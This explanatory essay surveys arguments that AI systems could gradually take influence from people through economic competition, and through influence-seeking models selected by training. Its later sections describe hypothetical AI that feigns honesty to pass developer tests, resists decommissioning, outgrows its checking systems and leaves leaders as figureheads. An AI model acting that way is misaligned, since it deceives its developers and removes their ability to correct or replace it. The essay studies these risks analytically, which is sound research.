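# Gradual accumulation of influence by AI systems deployed across the economy

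## What it means for AI systems to gain influence gradually

AI systems could gradually gain influence by taking over ordinary jobs in firms and governments, a few at a time and without breaking any laws or rules, until people direct those institutions much less than they used to. Researchers disagree about how likely this is and who would hold the influence that people had lost.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses its title phrase for a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without a seizure of power. The paper argues that these institutions treat people tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or taking their business elsewhere. The institutions also need people to do the work and pay taxes, which limits how badly they can treat people. If machines did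 the work, people would be less able to steer institutions, and institutions would need people less. The paper also extends the term *alignment* from AI systems to institutions. An AI system is aligned to the degree that it does what its developers and users intend, and an institution to the degree that it serves people's interests.

### Influence without authority

*Influence* here means the ability to change what firms, governments or the public do. It requires neither legal authority nor intent. A navigation app that sends drivers through a village changes life there, even though the app has no authority over the road and its makers may not know the village exists. *Leverage* is influence that comes from being hard to do without. Train drivers have leverage when they strike, and a hospital's scheduling software has it if switching the software off for a day would mean cancelling operations.

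*Delegation* means letting an AI system make, or effectively settle, a decision that a person used to make. A manager who approves every recommendation without reading it has delegated the decision, even though the manager still signs the form. A company's written procedures are therefore a poor guide to how much it has delegated.

Here, *human-level AI* means AI that can do roughly what a skilled person working remotely at a computer can do. This excludes physical work such as plumbing and most of nursing, and it doesn't require exceptional ability. Current systems meet this standard on only some tasks.

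Much of the writing on catastrophic AI risk concerns something faster than a gradual gain in influence. In his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He expressly sets aside subtler harms such as manipulation. Unlike a seizure of power, a slow loss of human influence may have no identifiable date or culprit. Each step is a purchase or a reorganisation that looked sensible to the manager who approved it. The manager could probably reverse it if anyone asked, but nobody has a reason to ask about any one step in particular.

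Kulveit and colleagues distinguish possible outcomes by how bad they would be. In one, *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off but have less and less influence over what happens. The labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers) falls towards zero, while people live on returns from capital or on public payments and the economy grows fast. That growth may hide their loss of influence. As a cultural parallel, the paper cites Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences than before but live in states where their cultures are marginal.

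In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer meet even their basic needs. This could happen because AI-run businesses outbid households for land, energy and raw materials, or because suppliers of human necessities lose their customers and close. Since machine thinking would be cheap in such an economy, Kulveit and colleagues expect engrossing entertainment to be plentiful while some necessities are out of reach.

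Relative disempowerment does not have to become absolute. A pensioner has little say over the economy but may still live comfortably for thirty years. However, the pensioner depends on other people continuing to pay, and can do little to make them pay if they stop.

### The limits on a single system

None of this looks plausible to someone watching one AI system at work. An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, to carry out multi-step tasks rather than only answer questions. Employers usually limit what an agent can do. They give it a narrow task, such as matching invoices to orders, and a spending cap, and they require a person to approve anything above a set threshold.

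One running copy of a model is called an *instance*, and thousands of instances can share the same trained model. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count an agent as one continuously running session. An instance does not last long. It ends when its session closes, and whatever it worked out is lost unless the employer has arranged for notes or files to pass to the next instance.

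An AI system has no legal personhood, the status that lets an entity own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. If an agent orders a thousand chairs for a company, the company is legally the buyer. Kulveit and colleagues mention the possibility that some systems may come to own themselves in practice, though the law would not yet recognize this.

A human clerk works under some of the same restrictions, including a narrow task and an approval limit. But the clerk also accumulates savings, friends in other departments and a memory of past disputes, and can resign. An instance in a typical deployment accumulates almost nothing, so a single instance has very little influence. Whether all the instances together also have little influence is a separate question, which can be partly answered with arithmetic.

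### How limited systems add up

In a hypothetical example, an insurer runs 200 instances of one model to settle small claims. Each instance handles 400 claims a day and may pay at most $5,000 per claim. Forty employees each review 50 of these claims a day.

- The instances settle 200 × 400 = 80,000 claims a day.
- The employees check 40 × 50 = 2,000 of them, or 2.5%.
- Suppose the model's judgement has a slight tilt, enough to change the outcome of 1% of claims. That is 800 claims a day.
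- At the cap of $5,000 each, the changed outcomes are worth up to $4 million a day, or up to $1 billion over 250 working days.

Every limit has held. No instance left its task or overspent, and the employees did all the checking that the insurer asked of them.

The reviewers might not notice the tilt. Their 2,000 claims include an average of 20 altered ones, or one per reviewer every two days, and if the tilt mainly affects borderline cases, each of those 20 decisions will look defensible. The insurer would have a better chance of noticing it by checking its totals. Suppose it normally pays 80% of claims. With 80,000 claims a day, chance moves that share by only about 0.14 percentage points, so a sudden one-point drop would stand out the next morning, as long as the mix of claims had stayed the same. But a tilt that wrongly refused 400 people and wrongly paid 400 others would leave the total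 unchanged, and to find it the insurer would have to guess which groups of claimants to compare.

The model in this example also gains leverage. Handling 80,000 claims a day at the reviewers' pace would take 1,600 people, and the insurer employs 40. The insurer could switch the model off this afternoon, but it could not then keep up with its claims.

It is fair to object that there is nothing new here. A credit-scoring formula tilts thousands of decisions in the same way, and so does a memo from head office. This is true, and it is a good reason to treat the example as an ordinary management problem on a larger scale. Two differences remain. A memo is written down where an auditor can read it, while a model's tilt appears only in its results. And 1,600 human claims handlers would each have their own prejudices, some of which would cancel out, whereas 200 instances of one model share theirs.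 (Whether models from different developers also lean the same way is a harder question, and the example does not touch it.)

### How many AI workers could run

The insurer needed only 200 instances. In his essay, Karnofsky made an early and much-simplified estimate of how many there might be in total. He took his inputs from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computation it would take to train and run an AI system with human-like abilities. Developers measure computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Karnofsky assumed that the system would arrive around 2036, and that it would take 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP to train and 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second to run one copy.

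A developer that has just finished training a model can run copies of it on the computers it owns or rents for training. The 10<sup>30</sup> operations used in training would run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. That is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for about a year each, which Cold Takes compared to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky used this estimate in an argument about AI populations that coordinate against humanity, but the calculation does not depend on that argument.

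The forecast is now mostly of historical interest, because there are real chips and models to count. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI's growth, made one such count of OpenAI's computers using figures from around September 2025. It estimated that the company's GPT-5 model produced about 19 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one), then used two methods to estimate how many tokens make a day's work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which implies 80 million "digital workers". Alternatively, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies 2.4 to 24 million. Combining the approaches gave a middle estimate of 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how many tokens correspond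 to a given amount of work.

Epoch's estimate of October 2026 counts agents instead of tokens, so it doesn't need the exchange rate, and it covers the whole world's supply of AI chips rather than one company's. The supply of a special kind of fast memory limits how many advanced AI chips manufacturers can make. As Li and Bye describe it, the method starts with projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027, works out how many Nvidia GB300-class chips that memory would allow, and multiplies by the number of agents one such chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million concurrent agents running frontier models, the most capable ones available.

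An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, including nights and weekends. A full-time employee works about 40, so one agent can supply the hours of about 4.2 employees. At that ratio, 33 to 171 million agents can work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time workers, which is the range Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*. That range already includes the extra hours, so multiplying it by 4.2 again would count them twice. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, by the estimate that Li and Bye use.

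The choice of model matters more than any other input. According to Stewart, the same chips would run 30 to 60 million agents on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

These numbers measure capacity, and fewer agents will probably be at work. Data centres may open late, and developers also need chips for other purposes, such as training new models. In one scenario, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the computing power goes to paying customers. That would leave about 7 to 34 million agents, working as many hours as 28 to 144 million full-time workers. At current prices, those customers would have to spend between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year, but the leading developers' combined revenue is on course for only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it keeps growing fivefold annually. Unless demand grows faster, many of the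 chips will be underused. Falling prices weaken this objection, since the same trillion dollars then buys more work. Research by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, summarised by Stewart, finds that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has been dropping by about 47% a quarter.

Hours worked also don't measure output, because an agent may work much faster than a person and do the job worse. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers. That concern applies strongly to research but hardly at all to insurance claims, which arrive as separate cases. For routine decisions of this kind, the headcount is a better guide to output, and the low figure of 33 million agents would staff 165,000 departments like the insurer's.

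### Where the influence goes

In the example, claims handlers and their managers used to be in charge of 800 decisions a day. They no longer are, and it is surprisingly hard to say who is in charge of those decisions now.

Perhaps the AI system itself gains the influence. This is most plausible if the tilt reflects an aim that the model picked up in training and that favours its own continued use, and it would take a different form if the law one day let AI systems own property and bargain for themselves. It may also be that nobody gains the influence. The insurer keeps the model because its rivals' models are just as cheap, the rivals keep theirs for the same reason, and competition produces an outcome that nobody chose. A third possibility is that the influence goes to the shareholders of the insurer, or of the company that supplies the model and can raise its price next year. Kulveit and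 colleagues observe that existing debate often focuses on this concentration of power in a few human hands, and they urge equal attention to the chance that much of it passes to AI systems. Finally, whoever gains the influence may not keep it for long, because refused claimants complain, journalists and regulators take an interest, and the insurer has to change the model or hire more people to check it.

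## The view that competition shifts influence to AI even when every system obeys

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence over the insurance business, and over much else, even if the insurer fixes the tilt and its model settles every claim exactly as the managers wish. Their argument requires organisations that hand work to machines to outperform, for long enough, organisations that keep it for people. No AI system has to disobey, deceive or have aims of its own.

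### The argument in six claims

The paper's reasoning runs as follows.

1. Large institutions, such as markets and governments, currently serve people's interests fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them that way by steering them on purpose and by being necessary.
3. If AI takes over human work and thought, both protections weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
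4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people. AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people have.
5. Institutions affect one another, so drift in one can cause or worsen drift in another.
6. If many of them drift at once, people could become unable to command resources or change outcomes, and might never recover. The version of the paper published at a machine learning conference in July 2025 calls this an existential catastrophe, a term for events that kill off humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

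Deliberate steering could weaken even when AI systems do as they are told, because it depends partly on people being needed. A strike works because the work stops, and a boycott works because the customers have money that the company wants. If companies no longer needed their labor or money, people could keep the legal right to do both and find that neither had any effect. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people underrate the protection they get from being needed, because they have never had to live without it.

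### Economy, culture and the state

Most households get their income by working, and firms make what households will buy. Workers also influence firms from inside, by objecting to a plan, resigning or tipping off a journalist. People displaced by earlier machines found other work that the machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would happen with AI that could do most cognitive work, because it could do most of the new jobs too. Firms would also hand it decisions, such as which supplier to use and what to build next. Households would account for less of the spending, and more firms would get their revenue from other firms.

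The paper gives four incentives for firms to go along with this. One is competitive pressure, since a firm that keeps slower and dearer human staff loses business to a firm that doesn't. Another is how easily developers can copy AI systems. An insurer that needs 100 more claims handlers must recruit and train them for months, but to get 100 more instances it only has to pay for the computing power. The law also treats the two differently. An employer owes human staff a minimum wage, safe conditions and usually social insurance contributions, and owes an AI system none of these. (A legislature could close that gap, so this is probably the least durable of the four incentives.)

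The remaining incentive comes from expectations, which can be partly self-fulfilling. A student who expects machines to translate contracts won't spend five years learning to do it. If enough students reason this way, a law firm that would prefer a human translator ten years from now won't find one.

Some managers already talk as if the pressure were real. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) recounts that Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. An executive cutting jobs has reasons to credit AI rather than admit to overhiring, so the case is better evidence of what managers expect their rivals to do than of what AI can replace.

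Culture, in the paper's sense, covers the beliefs, stories and customs that people pass on. Until recently, people had to write every song and preach every creed, and other people had to find them worth repeating. A belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out. AI systems can now write the material, choose who sees it and, increasingly, read it. They are cheap, available at any hour and able to suit each listener, so people have good reasons to use them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that what spreads would then depend less on whether it benefits people. This part of the argument is hard to test, because harmful ideas also spread easily before computers existed.

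States need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices. An official can refuse an order that seems unlawful, and a government that loses the cooperation of enough officials can't govern. A fully obedient AI system would carry out the order, so its obedience would remove a check on the government. Governments would have reasons to adopt such systems, because they want cheaper services and better security and fear that rival states would get ahead.

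David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, explained the political part of its argument to Rob Wiblin in a podcast interview recorded in August 2025. He said Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He expects politicians to rely on AI advice because it makes them more effective, and to end up mostly passing it on. He also expects unrest. A state can tolerate some road-blocking when most people have jobs to go to, but he thinks that if 30% or 40% of the population had unlimited free time, it would have to restrict protest or collapse. Wiblin saw a tension in people losing their political freedom because they had become such effective activists, and Duvenaud agreed that this was what he meant.

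His account of history is open to dispute. An obvious test is the record of rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil.

### Why one institution may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that drift in one institution would reinforce drift in the others, making it harder for people to use healthy institutions to repair the rest. Companies that earn most of the income can pay for lobbying, and lawmakers who listen to the lobbyists can help those companies earn more. If the same companies' AI systems also supply most of what voters read, the voters may not object.

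Redistribution is the natural remedy for lost wages, but it makes households dependent on the state. Take a household that gets $60,000 a year from employers and $5,000 from the government. After automation, the government taxes the AI companies, and the household gets $5,000 from work and $60,000 from the state. Its income hasn't changed. But previously a worker who disliked one employer could look for another, and now there is a single payer, which no longer needs the household's work or much of its tax. The household's security now depends on politics instead of the labour market, so the state has to be more trustworthy than before, even though it has less reason to be. Pensioners already depend on the state in this way, but they vote alongside workers who expect to be pensioners one day.

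Wiblin raised human ownership of the AI systems as another possible safeguard, since the profits would go to people, who would be richer than ever. Duvenaud replied that English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to others. The comparison is imperfect because the aristocrats owned the old source of wealth, while today's shareholders own the new one. His other example, the kings who kept their titles but became figureheads, fits better. It shows that formal ownership can outlast practical control, although the change took centuries and the new holders of power were also human. Duvenaud conceded that he had no decisive argument against the possibility of people collecting a small rent forever.

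All the feedback in this account makes matters worse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to this and calls the account technologically deterministic for leaving out organised opposition.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, set out one form of the argument in the first part of his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He starts by noting that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly. A city can try ten policing policies and keep the one that brings reported crime down fastest, but it can't tell from this whether there is less crime or whether fewer victims report it. Similarly, it is easier to find out what persuades voters than to help them work out what is true. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between what people can measure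 and what they want.

For a while people notice and repair the damage by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. But as the system grows more complicated, the repairs become too hard for unaided human reasoning, and people hand that job to trial and error as well. Police forces create a false sense of security and suppress complaints. Investors grow richer on paper while their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is changing the world. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Christiano, who called this scenario "going out with a whimper", doubts that everyone would ever agree at any one moment that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for some time.

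Christiano was describing what happens if developers fail to make AI systems try to do what people intend. A fully obedient system would tell the mayor that reports had fallen for the wrong reason. His story therefore doesn't quite support the claim that things could go wrong even when every system obeys. Kulveit and colleagues provide some of the missing support with their claim about existing bad incentives. A mayor facing re-election may like the low number of reports, and a loyal system will help keep it low.

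*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, focuses on markets. In its main story, companies buy software to help managers, then find that it can do the managers' jobs. Companies that hold back from automating fall behind. The mostly automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities begin to trade with one another faster than people can follow, and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They retire their human staff on generous terms and sell excellent goods at very low prices.

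The low prices make the web hard to challenge. The test under competition law is whether consumers are worse off, and they don't seem to be. The companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just placating it. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web for their basic needs and can't shut it down. The story ends in human extinction, as the companies use up farmland, drinking water and other things that machines can do without.

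Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks keep up with the automated companies and regulators demand proper reports, but business moves to countries with looser rules, and stricter countries relax theirs or lose importance. The ending is the same each time. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. People change places along the way, and someone who wanders off catches up, but the group still gets there. If competition works like this, fixing or closing one company will achieve little, because another will take over its role.

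Three stories by one writer can't establish that real markets behave this way, and the companies in them may not be obedient. Their true objectives are opaque and result from early training that rewarded productive business practices, so a critic can fairly call them misaligned. An obedient AI chief executive could compete just as hard and then pay the profits to the shareholders. Competition would then explain how much the companies produce, but not who decides what to do with it.

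For people to lose influence while every system obeys, the owners' own choices have to do the work. Imagine a freight company whose board reviews every large contract that its AI system negotiates. The review takes two days. A rival's board drops its review and wins the customers who want an answer within the hour, so the first board tells its system to stop asking. The system obeys, and from then on the board sees contracts only after the company has signed them. Both boards would prefer a world in which everyone reviewed contracts, but neither can bring it about alone. (Loyal AI advisers might help them to reach an agreement, which is the basis of one reply to this whole view.)

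In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes a related *accumulative* hypothesis. Smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption, build up and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with a *decisive* catastrophe, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a slow build-up, but in their account the deployments may all be useful and society need not collapse.

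### Drift without any change of policy

A small model shows how delegation can spread through a market without anyone deciding to delegate more. Suppose some firms let AI settle most of their decisions and the rest do not. The delegating firms start with 10% of sales. Their odds, meaning their sales divided by everyone else's, are 10/90, or about 0.11. Delegation makes them cheaper or quicker, so the odds grow by 20% a year. This would happen if, for example, the other firms grew by 5% a year and the delegating firms by 26%. After *t* years:

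odds = (1/9) × 1.2<sup>*t*</sup>, and market share = odds / (1 + odds)

The last column of the table assumes that AI makes 90% of decisions in the delegating firms and 10% in the others, and that the number of decisions a firm makes is proportional to its sales.

| Year | Odds | Delegating firms' share of sales | Share of all decisions settled by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 10% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 41% | 43% |
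| 20 | 4.26 | 81% | 75% |
| 30 | 26.4 | 96% | 87% |

No firm changes its policy in the 30 years, so a researcher who interviewed the managers every year would hear the same answers each time. Yet the share of the market's decisions made by AI would rise from under 20% to nearly 90%.

The drift depends entirely on the advantage. If a new rule or a change in customers' tastes removes it after year 10, the odds stop growing and the delegating firms stay at 41%. For the same process to return them to 10%, the other firms would need an equal advantage for the next ten years.

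The size of the advantage matters a great deal too. At 20% a year, the delegating firms reach half the market in about 12 years, compared with 45 years at 5% and about 220 at 1%. The right figure is probably smaller than the total savings from AI, because the model should count only the extra gain from giving up human control. An insurer might get most of the savings by letting AI process claims while people still set the rules and overturn results they dislike. If the extra gain is tiny, firms will hardly ever lose out to competitors by keeping people in charge.

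The model also leaves out several things that would change the speed of the shift. Managers copy successful rivals, which would make delegation spread faster. The advantage may shrink once every competitor can buy the same system, and some customers will pay more to deal with a person. The model also omits regulators and owners who could overrule the AI system. In a market where owners regularly do so, an 81% share for the delegating firms would overstate how much influence people had lost.

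In a model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, managers can see where replacing workers with AI is leading, and they carry on anyway. The model covers jobs and sales, not influence. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less, and every firm in the sector shares the lost sales.

In their illustrative figures, a task costs $100 in wages but $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. The displaced worker replaces 30% of the lost income from other sources and would have spent half of the other $70 in this sector, so the sector loses $35 in sales. In a market of ten equal firms, the one that automated the task bears only $3.50 of that loss. Each further task is harder to automate than the one before, and the firm keeps automating until the extra difficulty costs $66.50. The ten firms together would earn the most by stopping at $35. They therefore automate nearly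 twice as much as would maximize their combined profits, and would do so whatever they expected their rivals to do. A monopolist would stop at $35 because it would bear the whole loss in sales.

The basic model holds wages fixed and assumes that owners spend nothing in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that relaxing these assumptions doesn't eliminate the excess automation, and they favour taxing it. Their model is useful to the larger argument because it shows that foresight alone may not help when each firm gains by automating, regardless of what the others do.

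### How much replacement the argument needs

Much of this could happen while most people still have jobs. The freight company's board lost its say over contracts although the company laid no one off. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, similarly argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win business because they are faster, but their output reflects their human members' values less well, important work could drift away from human values long before it is fully automated.

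People can also lose skills under partial automation. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a finding that after doctors had worked with AI assistance for 12 weeks, their rate of detecting bowel growths without it was 21% lower. The paper's mathematical model predicts a sharp threshold of AI capability, at about 0.85 on the model's scale, beyond which people become dependent on the machine and don't easily recover. This threshold deserves much less weight than the measured detection rates because it comes from assumptions about how people learn and forget. If reviewers lose the skill to judge a machine's work, they can't supervise it properly even when their employer wants them to.

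Harmful incentives can also take effect without AI fully replacing human workers. A company can use AI to find its most persuadable customers while employing as many people as before.

For institutions to stop needing people, much more would have to be true. If human-level AI did all the desk work in a country, hospitals would still need nurses and the power grid would still need electricians. Those workers might earn more than they do now, and by striking they could stop much of the economy, including the data centres. Electricians would therefore gain some leverage even though accountants had lost theirs. People in general would lose leverage only if machines also did nearly all the physical work, or at least enough of it that nobody could cause serious disruption by striking.

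The same goes for the state, which has to listen to taxpayers as long as it gets much of its revenue from their work. The army and police may be an exception, because a government that automated only those could put down a protest without asking soldiers to fire on their neighbours. It would still need other people's taxes, though.

In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), everyone is unemployed only if no firm would gain by hiring anyone, even at the lowest wage a person would accept. In some versions of the model, unemployment rises gradually and then jumps as AI improves, so a decade of mild job losses would be weak evidence that losses would stay mild.

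Absolute disempowerment, in which people can't meet their basic needs, depends on a still longer chain of conditions. Duvenaud expects a long and comfortable period first, with cheap goods and luxury apartments, while the machine economy keeps doubling. The danger comes when land or energy runs short. The machine economy could then use a family's acre for something else, and others might come to see the family as selfish for living on it. Property law could interrupt this sequence at several points.

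*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates two conditions that are easy to confuse. People must lose their influence over civilisation's direction, and they must have no realistic way of ever regaining it. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules, so a rise in automation doesn't by itself show that either condition holds. Competition is a reason to expect people to lose influence, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody could restore it. Critch has to add a great deal to his stories (well-defended automated companies, and populations that would starve without them) before restoration becomes impossible.

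Duvenaud told Wiblin that he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at roughly 70% to 80%. He defines doom as the destruction of almost everything he values, and he includes a future in which most people have died and moderately interesting successors have replaced them. He said his figure would fall to perhaps 5% or 10% if he regarded flourishing competition among such beings as a good outcome. The estimate covers more than gradual disempowerment. He thinks the most likely future is one in which people go some way along that path, and then either fail to align their AI systems or lose control in a much faster takeover.

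## The view that AI systems with aims of their own gain influence by being useful

The freight company's AI system gained influence because the board gave up its reviews to win customers. The system would have gained this influence whatever its aims. In the second part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano asks what would happen if some AI systems did want influence, or acted as though they did. They would take the same jobs and do them equally well, so people might not notice a difference for years. The difference would become apparent when people tried to take the jobs back.

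*Influence-seeking* means behaviour that tends to keep or expand a system's own influence, whatever task its users have set. It doesn't require anything like human ambition. Christiano compares it to the behaviour of organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, all of which can come to dominate a larger system unless competition or deliberate effort holds them back.

### How training could favour influence-seeking

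Developers train an AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They set it tasks, score its attempts, and automatically adjust the model so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. The result is a *policy*, a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Developers can easily read the scores but have only rough ways of finding out why a policy scores well.

Christiano worries about what happens once training produces policies that understand the world, including the fact that developers deploy models that score well and discard the rest. Training will then reward policies that aim to gain influence as well as those that aim to do their task, because both will try to score well, the influence-seeking ones in order to be deployed.

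If developers respond by favouring models that seem honest and straightforward, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models. Thirty try to do what the developer intends, ten are influence-seeking, and sixty are bad at the work. A test of ability removes the sixty, which raises the influence-seekers' share from 10% to 25%. A test of honesty then exposes six of the ten, and their share falls to 4 in 34, or about 12%. The honesty test helps, but repeating it won't remove the remaining four, because it can't detect them.

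In practice, developers adjust one model gradually instead of picking from a hundred finished ones. Christiano finds this somewhat reassuring, because a model may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to raise its score. But if a more capable model still has an imperfect grasp of its goal, a little more influence-seeking may raise its score as much as a little more understanding would. He says he doesn't know how often influence-seeking would arise. He thinks it very plausible that it would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

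Developers could keep checking AI systems for aims of their own after deployment. Christiano calls such efforts "immune systems" and argues that they work only while the checkers, human or machine, understand more than the system they check. If AI systems came to out-think people, other AI systems would have to do the checking, and training could have given those systems aims of their own too.

### Whether training would produce such aims

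Christiano supports this step with general considerations and says it doesn't rest on a detailed account of how modern training works. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) supplies some of that detail by examining which motivations would lead a model to behave in ways that make training strengthen those motivations. A model could earn top scores because it wants high scores, because it wants to be deployed, or because it wants something in the distant future and treats deployment as a means to it. It could also have a patchwork of narrow habits, such as making its code pass whatever tests it encounters, that together score just as well. A model with such a patchwork might behave in deployment much as it did in training.

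Mallen and Shlegeris give reasons for and against expecting training to produce AI systems with aims of their own. A general aim helps in unfamiliar situations where no habit applies, so varied training favours it. Long-term scheming takes extra reasoning, which may fade if the model never needs to act on it during training. Training may also be too weak to determine which aims a model ends up with. Many current models probably finish training without ever trying certain kinds of cheating that would have raised their scores, so they stay closer to what they learned from human writing.

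One common argument for expecting trouble is that many long-term goals would make deployment useful to a model, while only a few amount to wanting the score itself, so a model with some long-term goal seems more likely. A reader of the essay objected that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. The objection seems right, since most printed words are spelled correctly even though there are far more ways to misspell them. *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up essay from Redwood Research, says it is "far from certain" that models which want high scores or deployment will arise. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists a desire for power or resources as just one of several hypotheses.

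An unintended aim need not lead to influence-seeking either. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith gives the example of a system that runs an electrical grid and is supposed to supply two towns, but supplies only one in certain storms. It is pursuing the wrong objective, and people may suffer, but it isn't trying to keep control of the grid. Carlsmith still expects systems that make plans and understand their own situation to seek power by default, because power helps with almost any objective. He presents this as an empirical prediction, whereas others have tried to prove something similar mathematically. Thorstad (2024) criticises those proofs in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. If the proofs fail, Carlsmith's prediction can still be true, but it needs support from observation.

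Some unintended aims may also be modest. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers grant a model what it wants when this requires little of them and the model hasn't been caught behaving dangerously. A model that wanted only a high score on its current task would be easy to satisfy, unlike one that wanted as much influence as possible.

A more basic objection is that it may make no sense to look for a model's "real" aims. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find technical and conceptual problems both with inferring goals from behaviour and with searching for them inside a model. Mallen and Shlegeris partly avoid the problem by using "motivation" only to predict what a model will do, without claiming anything about its inner workings. But according to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*,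 nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. Developers may therefore have to choose between explanations that their training data can't separate.

These objections refute the claim that training must produce influence-seeking, but they leave its likelihood unknown. Christiano never claimed that training must produce it, and in the comments on his essay he wrote that his median expectation was for people to solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

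### From usefulness to dependence

Christiano expects that if influence-seeking systems did reach the market, they would start by being helpful. They would provide services that make money for their owners, give sensible policy advice so that more people consult them, and try to make their users happy. At this stage an influence-seeking system would do its work well, and managers would give it more work because of its results.

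Occasionally a system would fail badly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a law enforcement system might resist when officials tried to decommission it. People would broadly understand why these failures were happening, but they would find it hard to estimate the risk across the whole economy, and reducing it might be expensive.

The decisive change comes when society could no longer recover from a *correlated failure*, in which many systems go wrong at the same time because they share a model, training or circumstances. Before that point, a system that misbehaves is replaced, so even one that seeks only influence has reason to behave. Afterwards, people can't replace the systems they depend on, so the threat of replacement no longer works. Christiano thinks an unrecoverable failure would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.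 A few systems would fail and disrupt the conditions that others rely on, causing more failures, and frightened people would make things worse. Unlike an ordinary disaster, this one would leave powerful influence-seeking systems in place when it ended.

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Richard Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose, and so would police one another. He pointed out that the world's leaders could all launch coups tomorrow, but they have no way to commit to acting together. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that tight coordination might be unnecessary, since many military commanders seized power during China's warlord era without an elaborate pact. AI systems might also fear that people would eventually organise to take their influence back, which would make waiting risky.

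Ngo answered that it depends on how much power each system holds. He thought a group of systems would find it difficult to bring about a catastrophe if the rest opposed them and each had about as much power as a company has now, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country. His objection is therefore reasonably strong for the early years of a gradual shift and weaker later on. It also applies only to the violent ending. As Dai noted, systems that expected to gain control anyway would have no reason to cause a disaster. They could leave people with what they had and keep growing.

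Christiano's own quieter ending doesn't require a disaster either. In it, police forces, government offices and armies automate, and leaders come to depend on a complicated system. One day they find that they still have their titles but no longer control what these institutions do. For example, a general issues an order and nothing happens. The government tries to respond, but its response has to pass through the same systems. Christiano adds that influence-seeking systems could reach a similar position legally.

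Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, examines why people might be unable to undo their reliance on AI. Clarke is writing about the first part of Christiano's essay, but two of the reasons also apply to the second part. Society may no longer function without the systems, and the systems themselves may resist repairs. Clarke compares this to the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because rival chiefs had them, and trade with the British made many people better off at first, but manipulation, confiscation and war followed. The parallel shows that useful trade can lead to a loss of control. However, the British had interests of their own from the start, and it remains uncertain whether the same is true of AI systems.

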